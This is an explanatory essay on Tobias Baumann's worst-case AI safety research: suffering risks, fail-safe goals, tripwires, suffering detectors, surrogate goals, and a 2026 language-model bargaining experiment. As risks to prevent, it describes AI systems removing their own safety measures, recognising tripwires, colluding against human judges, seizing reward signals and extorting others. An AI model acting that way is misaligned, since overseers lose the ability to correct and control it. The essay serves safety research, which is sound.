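# Tobias Baumann on Worst-Case AI Safety and the Book Avoiding the Worst

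## Suffering risks and the 2016 proposal for fail-safe AI

Worst-case AI safety is Tobias Baumann's name for technical research that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, in 2020 and wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). Most people in AI safety try to make AI systems do what humans want. Baumann holds that the field should also aim to prevent the worst outcomes, because attempts to get AI right can fail in many ways and some failures would cause far more suffering than others. The idea goes back to a report that Lukas Gloor wrote in June 2016 for the Foundational Research Institute, a small group in Berlin.

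### What an s-risk is

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future contains suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has existed so far. Farms and slaughterhouses kill about 70 billion land animals a year, but Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come true. To count as one, the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

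Suffering on such a scale becomes conceivable once a civilisation settles space and can create artificial minds. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of the minds around one such star lived in misery, they would outnumber the present human population by more than a thousand to one. These are estimates of physical capacity, and nobody knows whether anyone will ever use it.

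S-risks differ from extinction risks because a dead universe contains no suffering. The two are often grouped together as existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for threats that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) describes an empty universe as an existential catastrophe without suffering, whereas an AI that escapes human control could bring both. A thriving civilisation whose computers relied on processes that feel pain would be an s-risk but perhaps not an existential risk, though Baumann adds that this depends on what "potential" means. Anyone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will regard every s-risk as existential.

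Dystopias also differ from s-risks. A brutal world government could make life dreadful for everyone on Earth, and the suffering could still fall far short of astronomical scale. Conversely, the citizens of a future with an s-risk might live very well if the victims were simulated minds they never thought about.

Baumann divides s-risks by how they would arise:

- Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other aim. An AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people in order to predict human behaviour, and the simulated people might be able to suffer.
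- Agential s-risks come from deliberate harm, as when a sadistic dictator gains control of powerful technology.
- Natural s-risks come from processes that no agent directs. Wild animals on Earth suffer hunger, disease and predation, and the same could be true on a great many planets.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because there is no sign of life elsewhere. He presents all these scenarios as informed guesses and thinks that together they may make up only a small fraction of s-risks.

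In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni lists reasons to doubt that s-risks are likely enough to work on: there is no direct evidence for such catastrophes, and most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future towards something other than suffering. He judges the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Baumann replies in the FAQ that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be significant even if each scenario is improbable. This reasoning is sound but limited, because ten independent routes with a probability of one in a million each add up to only about one in a hundred thousand, and no one has a defensible figure for any of them. Baumann also cites the precedent of factory farming, which began as an efficient way to meet the demand for cheap meat, without anyone setting out to make animals suffer.

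### Alignment and suffering-focused ethics

Alignment means designing AI systems so that they reliably pursue what their designers or users value. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its designers intended. Alignment does not require the designers' values to be good, so a perfectly aligned AI could pursue cruel goals.

How much weight s-risks deserve depends partly on ethics. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. It includes negative utilitarianism, which in its pure form recognises no other moral goal, but also pluralist views, which treat suffering as one of several things that matter, and views that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. Many philosophers, for example, hold that it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one. In a 2020 question-and-answer thread on the Effective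 Altruism Forum, Baumann said it was a misconception to equate the whole family with negative utilitarianism, as outsiders often do. When a commenter objected that some suffering-focused views would have happy people choose death over a small risk of agony, Baumann agreed that this was true of those views but denied that it was true of the rest.

In his FAQ, Baumann borrows a rough calculation from the researcher David Althaus. It multiplies the number of units of happiness a person thinks necessary to make up for one unit of suffering by the ratio of suffering to happiness that the person expects in the future. The higher the product, the stronger the case for working on s-risks rather than extinction risks. Someone who thinks 10 units of happiness are needed and expects one part suffering to a hundred parts happiness gets 0.1, and has reason to put humanity's survival first. Someone with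 the same forecast who thinks 1,000 units are needed gets 10, and has reason to put s-risks first.

In the 2020 thread, Baumann acknowledged that the priority given to s-risks depends heavily on moral views. He guessed that his factual beliefs, combined with the values of the philosopher William MacAskill, would probably not make s-risks a top priority, though they would still deserve some concern. A moral view need not be extreme to give them more weight, since a high but finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness is enough.

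### Gloor's argument

Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) opens with a list of what has to go right before AI can deliver a utopia. The right people must build the system that first gains a decisive advantage over its competitors. They must know how to give a machine values and have a satisfactory account of which values to choose. They may also have to settle open questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and guard against failures that are hard to anticipate. Gloor hoped that the people attempting this would succeed, but he focused on what happens if they don't. He thought that things could then go wrong "to very different degrees".

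Gloor argues that a misaligned AI could cause suffering even if its goals had nothing to do with living beings. To pursue almost any large goal, it would want resources, most of which lie in space, and it would need workers, scientists and machinery to get them. Some of those workers might be minds that can suffer. If suffering made them even slightly more useful, an AI with no preference against it would build them. The AI might also simulate the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want, and the simulated animals might feel what real ones do. Suffering might also result if the AI fought other AIs. Gloor acknowledges that his evidence that artificial workers could suffer is thin. Evolution has produced plenty of sentient minds, which "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest ways to make a mind also give it a capacity for suffering.

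In these scenarios the suffering comes from what the AI builds along the way, which led Gloor to the surprising conclusion that an AI with a modest goal might cause more of it than an AI with an ambitious one. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to limit its computing, because any matter it uses for simulations can't become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip needs almost nothing for the goal itself, which leaves a galaxy's worth of resources for guards, research and forecasts of distant threats. Both might kill everyone on Earth, but the protector might then create far more suffering. Gloor credited the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, but noted that protectors may be easier to strike deals with and might end up making paperclips for somebody else. The example is simplified, but it shows how two futures that both count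 as "AI destroys humanity" could differ enormously in the suffering they contain.

Gloor also worried about near misses, in which the AI is almost aligned and the remaining error might lead to worse suffering than complete misalignment would. Gloor imagines an AI with the goal of filling the universe with humanlike beings in good conditions, where a programming mistake makes the conditions terrible. Suffering could also result from an AI that does exactly what its designers asked for. They might want to punish sinners or to give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens inside it, or they might care only about humans.

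Gloor then turned to strategy, arguing that it should be easier to avoid a set of terrible outcomes than to achieve one highly specific good one. Gloor added that hardly anyone was working on this, and that people with very different values could support the work because almost nobody wants vast suffering.

The claim about many values is the most secure of these. The claim about ease is an intuition that there are many more ways to avoid the worst futures than to reach the best one. But that helps only if someone can influence which future comes about, and in 2016 Gloor had only preliminary, untested ideas for doing so. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, a later announcement from the institute's successor, the departing director admits to having become convinced that no one can tell whether efforts against s-risks reduce suffering or increase it. The center's other conceptual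 researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

### The fail-safe measures

A fail-safe measure is a design feature that limits the damage if the attempt to align an AI fails. Gloor's clearest example is a backup goal. Designers would give the AI an ambitious main goal and a set of safety criteria, and a simpler, more modest goal would take over if the main goal failed to meet them. Gloor acknowledged that people with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and that the switch would have to happen under the right circumstances. The second difficulty looks severe, because the switch must work in a system where something else has already gone wrong.

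Backup goals depend on designers who worry about safety. For those who don't, Gloor suggested dummy goals, which researchers would use while testing early systems. A dummy goal would be easy to program, interesting enough to serve as a measure of progress, and harmless if the system unexpectedly surpassed human intelligence. He gave no example of a goal that meets all three conditions.

Other proposals concern which problems researchers should tackle first. Researchers could compare the known methods of giving an AI values, ask how bad the result would be if each method failed at its weakest point, and work on the one least likely to end in a near miss. They could also concentrate on whichever kind of AI would fail worst. Gloor's candidate was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward signal. A clever enough system might seize control of the signal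 and set it permanently to the maximum. Almost its only remaining goal would then be security, which would make it a paperclip protector. If the reasoning about protectors holds, safety work on reinforcement learning is worth more than it appears, and Gloor mentioned research on how to interrupt such systems safely. He warned that none of this work should speed up AI development, least of all in the approaches that are hardest to control.

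Gloor thanked the writer Brian Tomasik for the report's central idea. He explained that the institute had been slow to reach it because its researchers had focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering, and had overlooked that some parts of the field might be much better than others.

### Superintelligence as cause and cure

Gloor and his colleague Kaj Sotala turned this material into a journal article the following year. They argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cause or prevent them.

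Many bad futures could come about without anyone intending harm, and a superintelligence with supreme power and decent values could prevent them. Suppose that human minds can run on computers, and that anxious or unhappy copies work harder than contented ones. Firms that used miserable copies would outcompete the others, and any firm that stopped would fall behind. The superintelligence could end such a race. It could also stop people from using new technology for cruelty.

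The same power makes superintelligence a possible cause of suffering risks if it is in the wrong hands or has the wrong goals. The article repeats Gloor's examples of suffering workers and simulations, and develops the idea of a near miss. An AI that learned its values from human history might pick up the wrong parts of it. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women "improper" dreams, and they thought preventing these was more important than relieving the pain.

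Sotala and Gloor also report arguments against their position. One is that people are "not evil, just lazy" and put up with factory farming because it is the cheapest way to make meat, so they will drop it once there is a cheaper alternative. Sotala and Gloor partly agree, but reply that efficiency can lead to either more or less suffering. They support their claim about probability with plausible mechanisms and historical parallels but give no numerical estimate, so the article does not justify the word "comparable".

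The two authors consider a wider range of remedies than Gloor had alone. They first recommend ordinary alignment research, because most humans do not want suffering. They then return to the backup goal, warning that if this goal were reducing suffering, a rival AI could extort concessions by threatening to create suffering.

They also discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI contains a full representation V of what humans value and tries to maximise it. One misplaced minus sign would make it maximise −V, which might produce something close to the worst possible world. Yudkowsky proposes never giving the AI a complete V, so that no simple error can make it pursue what people dread most. DiGiovanni's guide describes a sign error that occurred at OpenAI. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce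 as much of that text as it could.

### Baumann and the institute

Sotala and Gloor thank Tobias Baumann, among others, for comments. He earned a master's degree in mathematics at Ulm University in 2016, according to Sentientism's *Tobias Baumann* profile, and then worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital. He later did research at University College London on how artificial learners can come to cooperate. Most of his writing is about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, especially how to avoid the worst outcomes.

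By December 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Berlin charity that ran the Foundational Research Institute, had listed "worst-case AI safety" among the institute's research areas for the coming year. In February 2018 the institute's blog published Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), which describes one worst-case safety measure. Much of the early writing on s-risks came from this circle, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

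The institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, explaining that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Baumann was a trustee of the center in late 2021, and its *CLR Fund* page lists him as one of three managers who approved a research grant in March 2026.

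## The safety measures Baumann proposed in 2017, and how they have fared

On 16 September 2017 Baumann published *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* on his website, a list of six kinds of safety measure that researchers could work on. Some resembled Gloor's proposals and others came from mainstream AI safety. Baumann claimed credit only for collecting them and pointing out how they relate to s-risks, and he warned that many or all of them might turn out not to be feasible. In December he added the surrogate goal, which has since led to a series of formal papers and an experiment.

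### Redundant safety measures

Engineers often protect critical systems with backups, such as a spare generator. Baumann suggested doing the same with AI, by combining many safety measures so that at least one might work if the others failed. Designers could forbid the AI to create large amounts of suffering, or penalise it heavily for doing so. They could train separate neural networks to spot actions that would lead to suffering and shut the system down. They could also require the AI to get human approval before doing anything closely linked to suffering, such as creating new sentient beings.

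Baumann thought this was probably a poor way to align an AI but might be good enough to prevent the worst outcomes. An AI that can't carry out its preferred plan will tend to turn to the most similar plan that nobody has blocked. The substitute may be no closer to what humans want, which is a problem for alignment. For preventing s-risks, it is enough if the substitute involves far less suffering, though Baumann could only hope it would.

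A penalty for suffering may also be too small. Suppose an AI earns one point for every paperclip, without limit, and loses a million points if it causes an s-risk. It will cause the s-risk whenever that yields more than a million extra paperclips. If paperclips can never earn it more than 1,000 points in total, the penalty always outweighs them. Baumann therefore considered the approach more promising for AIs whose other goals are bounded. As an alternative, he suggested deciding what the AI does by a vote among its goals, with a large share of the votes going to avoiding suffering.

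Baumann worried most that an AI would by default have an incentive to remove its safety measures, for instance by rewriting its own code, because they get in the way of its goals. Designers might avoid this by building the measures into the goals, but he acknowledged that nobody had a rigorous way to do it.

Redundancy also depends on measures failing for different reasons. If five measures each fail half the time, all five fail together about 3% of the time when their failures are independent and 50% of the time when they are perfectly correlated, in which case four of the measures add nothing. Even a 10% chance of a fault that disables all five raises the chance of total failure from about 3% to about 12%, assuming each measure still fails half the time overall.

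Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this problem by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easiest to use with today's models, such as training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned something dangerous from its training. Dung and Mai describe their judgements as exploratory, and they did not assess measures against s-risks. But Baumann's examples also share weaknesses. The penalty, the monitoring networks and the approval rule all require some way to recognise suffering or its close correlates, and an AI that could rewrite its own code might remove all three. The 3% figure is therefore much too optimistic for this set of measures.

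The general idea of layered protection, or "defence in depth", has nevertheless become common. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind uses it against misuse. AI companies have thus adopted redundancy for ordinary safety, although Baumann doubted that it was a good route to alignment.

### Tripwires and adversarial teams

Tripwires switch off or destroy an AI that starts to behave dangerously. Designers offer the AI a tempting but forbidden opportunity, and taking it triggers the tripwire. Baumann wanted tripwires aimed at the behaviour most likely to lead to s-risks. One would test whether the AI would pursue a large gain that caused vast suffering as a side effect, and another whether it would use extortion to gain power. He called the approach "rather flaky" because a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap that humans could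 design. Tripwires are therefore more useful against systems that cannot yet recognise them.

Baumann also proposed having a highly capable AI search for inputs that might lead a new system to cause an s-risk. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested having "red teams" look for situations in which a system would fail catastrophically. Developers could use any inputs the AI found in the next round of training, and a failed search would be some evidence of safety. Baumann noted that this works best if the AI doing the search is more capable than the one being tested. This seriously limits the method's use on the most capable system in existence.

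A related proposal uses teams of AIs. Team A tries to convince a human judge that a plan is good, and Team B tries to convince the judge that it is flawed. Baumann added a Team C, which argues that carrying out the plan would be an s-risk. This makes sense because a judge who hears only that a plan has flaws may not learn whether they are minor or catastrophic. Baumann left open whether the arrangement would be practical. Dung and Mai find several weaknesses in debate between AIs, including that the debaters might collude against the humans and that a human judge could not follow debaters above some level of ability. A third team would solve neither problem, though it might make collusion harder.

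### Detecting suffering

Many of these measures need a definition of suffering that a machine can apply. Baumann had discussed this problem in June 2017 in *Training neural networks to detect suffering*. A network could learn from photographs of war atrocities labelled "suffering" and photographs of libraries labelled "no suffering". It could then monitor an AI's output, predictions or even internal reasoning, and shut the AI off if necessary. Unlike many safety proposals at the time, this was partly feasible with existing methods. Researchers at Cambridge had already built a system that assessed how much pain sheep were in.

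Baumann thought the simple version was "bound to fail" because the network would learn what suffering looks like in pictures and miss it in unfamiliar forms, especially in software. This is a serious limitation because many of the s-risks that concern him involve artificial minds.

Baumann suggested that an AI might instead infer suffering from behaviour, since an outcome that a being struggles to prevent may involve suffering. Brian Tomasik objected that an AI could remove the being's ability to struggle. Baumann then proposed asking whether the being would struggle if it could. Tomasik replied with the example of an electron connected to a recording that plays "Get away from me" whenever a negative charge approaches. The combined system seems to struggle, but the added equipment produces most of that behaviour. Unless someone can specify which additions are allowed, the revised test would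 find suffering almost anywhere.

Baumann expected suffering to be easier to specify than the whole range of human values. He also wanted a formal account of extortion, so that an AI could tell a threat from an ordinary trade, but a rigorous definition remained "elusive".

### Backup goals and safer tests

The fifth proposal was a version of Gloor's backup goal. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the institute, had recast that goal as a second utility function in a paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk dates to October 2016. A utility function scores each possible outcome, and an agent with one tries to get the highest score. Baumann wanted the second function to favor caution over ambition. It might make the AI averse to risk, for example, so that the AI would rather compromise with other agents than fight them. He acknowledged that such an AI might be safer but achieve less.

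Designers could write both functions into a single rule, such as "pursue this goal unless it has failed, in which case pursue that one". The AI might then have no reason to resist the switch, because switching would already be part of its goal. Baumann left open how to test whether the main function had failed. The proposal assumes that advanced AI will have a utility function. The copy of the post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog omits this proposal and includes only the other five measures.

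The sixth proposal concerns accidents during testing. Like Gloor with his dummy goals, Baumann wanted developers to give an AI under test a simple goal that would not lead to vast suffering if the AI escaped. They could also design tests in which the AI does not need to model other minds, since such models might suffer and could help the AI extort people. Baumann's main concern was that a test must be complex enough to show what an advanced system can do. A test that leaves out other minds also reveals little about how the system would treat them.

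### Gloor's change of mind

Gloor later wrote, in a comment under Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), that most of his own 2016 ideas now seemed inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He disliked many of the ideas in the "Focus areas" post for similar reasons. He tentatively preferred research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals, and on how an AI could safely carry out a decisive task before anyone had fully specified human values. Baumann replied to other parts of the comment but did not defend the measures.

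This criticism carries weight because Gloor's report had started the work. However, Gloor did not assess the measures one by one, and "clumsy" fits some better than others. A hard-coded ban on suffering is crude, but adversarial testing has much in common with mainstream research.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to draw threats away from what an agent cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name and published the first post on it.

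In Baumann's post, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, Alice makes herself also care strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If U is her original utility function and V represents her aversion to the sphere, her new utility function is U' = U + V. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

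Suppose, for example, that Bob demands 10 units of money and that Alice's death would be as bad for her as losing 1,000 units. She pays 80% of the time when threatened, and Bob carries out the threat half the times she refuses. Without the surrogate goal, her expected loss is 108 units, of which 8 come from paying and 100 from the chance of death. If Bob always threatens the sphere instead, her expected loss by her original values is only 8. If he switches to the sphere in 70% of cases, it is 38. The benefit comes entirely from threats that Bob carries out, since Alice pays as often as before.

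Baumann set out four conditions that a surrogate goal should meet:

- It should not interfere with Alice's other goals. Platinum spheres of that size do not normally occur, so she can live as before. She could also arrange to care about them only when someone makes a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.
- It should protect the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a death threat would hit both goals at once. Bob might also threaten her life and the sphere together to raise the stakes. Baumann suggested making her dislike of spheres grow with their size, so that Bob could raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one.
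- It should be credible. Bob will threaten the sphere only if he believes that Alice cares about it, and once she does care, she has a reason to keep it secret.
- It should be neutral towards the threatener, making threats neither more nor less attractive. If threats became more attractive, Alice would face more extortion. If they became less attractive, Bob might punish her for adopting the surrogate, and he would aim the punishment at her original goal.

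Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. For example, better mining technology could make the sphere cheap. Surrogate goals can also fail in groups. If Alice's relatives all want her to live but each has a different surrogate goal, a threat to her life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere affects only her, so Bob might go back to threatening her life. Baumann proposed a shared scheme that gives similar surrogates to people with similar goals, but he did not know how agents would agree on one.

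Baumann thought the method was more realistic for AI systems than for humans, who can't easily choose what to care about. Developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start, and other systems might be able to inspect it.

### Would an agent keep its surrogate goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined an AI whose worst possible outcome is that a certain meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with such papers instead of creating what humans dread most. Anyone trying to extort the AI would also threaten to produce these papers.

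Yudkowsky rejected this solution because the AI's goals would not be reflectively consistent, meaning that the AI would want to change them once it thought about them. It would realise that its aversion to the papers was the only reason anyone might produce them, so the best way to prevent them would be to build a successor without the aversion, which would remove the protection.

Baumann agreed that Alice would have this incentive and might drop the sphere or protect it with another surrogate goal. But he did not think the problem insurmountable, because she could also come to value keeping her new goals for their own sake. He admitted that it was unclear how to implement this, and that making further changes impossible could prevent useful ones. He also pointed to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy for all situations instead of the best act in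 each one. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious because that is the best policy for its original goals, so it would not need to change them. The charge of inconsistency would not apply to that kind of agent, but nobody has shown that real AI systems will reason this way.

### Private information and the price of protection

Baumann himself found two further obstacles. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), he observes that Bob may know things that Alice does not, such as how hard it would be for him to obtain platinum. She may think she has made the sphere the better target when he still finds it easier to threaten her life. She can make the sphere a more attractive target to be safe, but that weakens her bargaining position.

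The other obstacle is a conflict between credibility and non-interference. People usually judge what others want by watching what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, which shows that she values her life, but she never does anything about platinum spheres. She could demonstrate that she cares about them by spending resources on preventing them, but that would leave fewer for her real goals. Baumann hoped that developers could make AI systems' goals transparent, so that such demonstrations would be unnecessary.

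In December 2019 he put the problem of private information into a mathematical model. In Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, θO is Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat against Alice's original goal, and θS is his payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate. Only Bob knows these values. He targets the surrogate if θS is greater than θO. If T is the harm to Alice from a threat against her original goal and p is the probability that Bob carries out his threat, the surrogate improves her expected payoff by

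p × T × P(θS > θO),

where the last term is the probability that Bob prefers the surrogate. Against this, Alice loses bargaining power whenever Bob finds the surrogate cheaper to attack. Her expected loss is α/2 times the average of θS − θO, counting negative differences as zero, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how credible the threat is.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average payoff from attacking the surrogate is higher by μ. With α set to 1, his formulas give these values:

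| Surrogate's average advantage to Bob (μ) | Chance that Bob targets it | Alice's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Raising μ from 2 to 3 adds only six percentage points of protection but increases the loss by almost half. Whether this is worth it depends on T. The additional protection would easily justify the larger loss against a threat of astronomical suffering, but Alice might do better with no surrogate at all against minor threats.

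Baumann's companion model in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) covers the case where Bob is unsure how much pressure a threat against the surrogate would exert. If he is cautious, he may prefer to threaten the original goal even when the surrogate looks more vulnerable on average. In one of Baumann's examples, the logarithm of Bob's estimate has a variance of 4 for the surrogate and zero for the original goal. The surrogate's median vulnerability must then be more than seven times the original goal's before Bob will switch. Baumann did not know whether real situations would involve such steep trade-offs.

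### Safe Pareto improvements and the 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed the idea into a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their setting, people send delegates to negotiate for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. The people look for new instructions that would leave everyone at least as well off however the delegates would otherwise have behaved. Surrogate goals are a special case. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, extended the theory to AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings.

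All this work was theoretical until April 2026, when Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an equally expensive threat to harm the person it represented. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

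They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used a program to ask the model three separate questions: whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, what the corresponding ordinary threat would be, and how to respond to that ordinary threat. The model answered the last question without seeing any mention of surrogate goals, so it could not refuse just because it knew the threat was harmless. The fourth method added fine-tuning to the step that translated the surrogate threat into an ordinary one.

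Fine-tuning matched the model's usual responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step method is not quite fair, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that the three-step method produced valid results for just 55 of its 101 scenarios. Both methods more clearly outperformed the simple prompt.

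The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 other scenarios to check whether the models had become too likely to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the probability of such actions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 had no such drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in these tests.

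In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers added instructions to produce more varied and sensible responses, which they then tried to reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that a model can transfer a given way of responding from one kind of threat to another, but not that the original responses were wise.

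The experiment also tests only the threatened side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, although an outsider might be unable to verify that an agent's owner had installed the three-step program. The experiment also did not show that threateners would switch targets. In this design the agent cares equally about both threats, so a threatener has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal. The team did its fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models it used, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations behind. Newer models may follow the simple prompt much better, or may refuse more often once they recognize that a threat is harmless.

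## The 2018 argument that this work is separate from alignment and complements it

A surrogate goal could be useful even in an AI that does exactly what its designers want, because other agents might still threaten it. In his 2018 post *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann argued more generally that preventing s-risks should be a separate goal of AI safety. He thought alignment work might help prevent them but was unlikely to be the best way to do so.

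### Baumann's premises

Baumann defined worst-case AI safety as technical work to prevent an advanced AI from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to its other goals, and to keep conflicts among AIs, or between AIs and humans, from escalating into very bad outcomes. To prevent such escalation, designers would have to ensure that nobody gains by creating suffering to extort the AI, and stop the AI from making or carrying out illegitimate threats. Baumann thought that international cooperation, AI policy and efforts to improve society's values could also reduce s-risks, and he did not know whether technical work was more valuable.

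Worst-case AI safety is broader than fail-safe design because it also includes surrogate goals in aligned AI. These are not fail-safe measures, since the AI has the goals its designers intended and the danger comes from someone else.

The argument that this work is separate from alignment starts from the premise that an AI under human control could still cause s-risks. Its owners might be cruel, or might not care about the minds it creates. Effective Altruism Forum writers jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) make this premise central in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, warning that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in society's moral blind spots.

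Baumann accepted that an aligned AI might be less likely to lead to s-risks, all things considered, but he thought it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce them. Likewise, he wrote that research on worst-case safety is unlikely to be the best way to align an AI.

He also called the two kinds of work "complementary, not opposed", since an AI can both be under control and have many precautions against suffering. He expected few strong trade-offs because people will design artificial agents from scratch. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because developers train large models rather than specifying them part by part, and training for one purpose can disturb other behaviour. The 2026 experiment with surrogate goals is somewhat reassuring because its two best methods had little or no effect on the models' scores in ability tests.

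Trade-offs can also arise in AI research and development. Researchers who work on one problem have less time for the other. And if some AI systems can suffer, the methods that developers use to align them, such as deceiving them in tests or repeatedly retraining them, might harm them on a large scale. Alignment itself could then add to the suffering that Baumann wants to prevent. His post does not consider this conflict.

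### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Baumann then asked whether worst-case AI safety deserves people's time, using three criteria common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

On importance, he assumed that advanced AI will transform the long-term future. Given that, he thought the choice between alignment and worst-case safety depended mainly on values, as with s-risks in general. People who place great value on a utopia will tend to favour alignment, though someone whose idea of utopia is very unusual might do better to promote it than to help align AI with ordinary human values.

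On tractability, he argued, much as Gloor had, that preventing particular bad outcomes is less ambitious than giving an AI all human values, especially if those values are complex and easy to get wrong. He did not know how large this advantage was. The main difficulty might be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave, which both kinds of work would face. He also acknowledged that early research could prove useless if AI was far off or took an unexpected form, but replied that this applied equally to alignment, so worst-case safety was "still at least as tractable". Since a shared obstacle cannot show which problem is easier, this conclusion depends entirely on the claim that preventing s-risks is less ambitious.

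On neglectedness, Baumann observed that few people worked on AI safety and that most of them focused on alignment. He added that a problem is not really neglected if many people will work on it later, and he predicted that alignment would attract far more of that future work.

### When each kind of work reduces the risk more

A formula makes the argument for separateness easier to test. Let S stand for the event that an s-risk comes about, and suppose for now that an AI is either aligned or misaligned:

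P(S) = P(aligned) × P(S | aligned) + P(misaligned) × P(S | misaligned)

P(S | aligned) is the probability of an s-risk if the AI is aligned. Alignment work raises P(aligned), while worst-case work lowers P(S | aligned), P(S | misaligned) or both.

Baumann gave no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of alignment is 60%, and the probability of an s-risk is 1% with an aligned AI and 5% with a misaligned one. The total risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. An alignment project that raises the chance of alignment to 70% lowers the total to 2.2%. A worst-case project would have to cut both conditional risks by about 15% to achieve the same reduction. The table repeats the calculation for other conditional risks.

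| P(S given aligned) | P(S given misaligned) | Total risk | Reduction from 10 points more alignment | Cut in both conditional risks with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 15% |
| 1% | 10% | 4.6% | 0.9 points | 20% |
| 4% | 5% | 4.4% | 0.1 points | 2% |

The comparison depends mostly on the gap between the risk if AI is aligned and the risk if it is misaligned. If misaligned AI is much more dangerous, alignment work is a good way to reduce s-risks, and that is no coincidence. If aligned AI is almost as dangerous, even a weak precaution does more good than a large improvement in alignment. If aligned AI is more dangerous, perhaps because cruel people control it, alignment work increases the risk. These comparisons ignore how hard each improvement is. A 15% cut in risk might be far harder or far easier to achieve than a ten-point increase in the chance of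 alignment.

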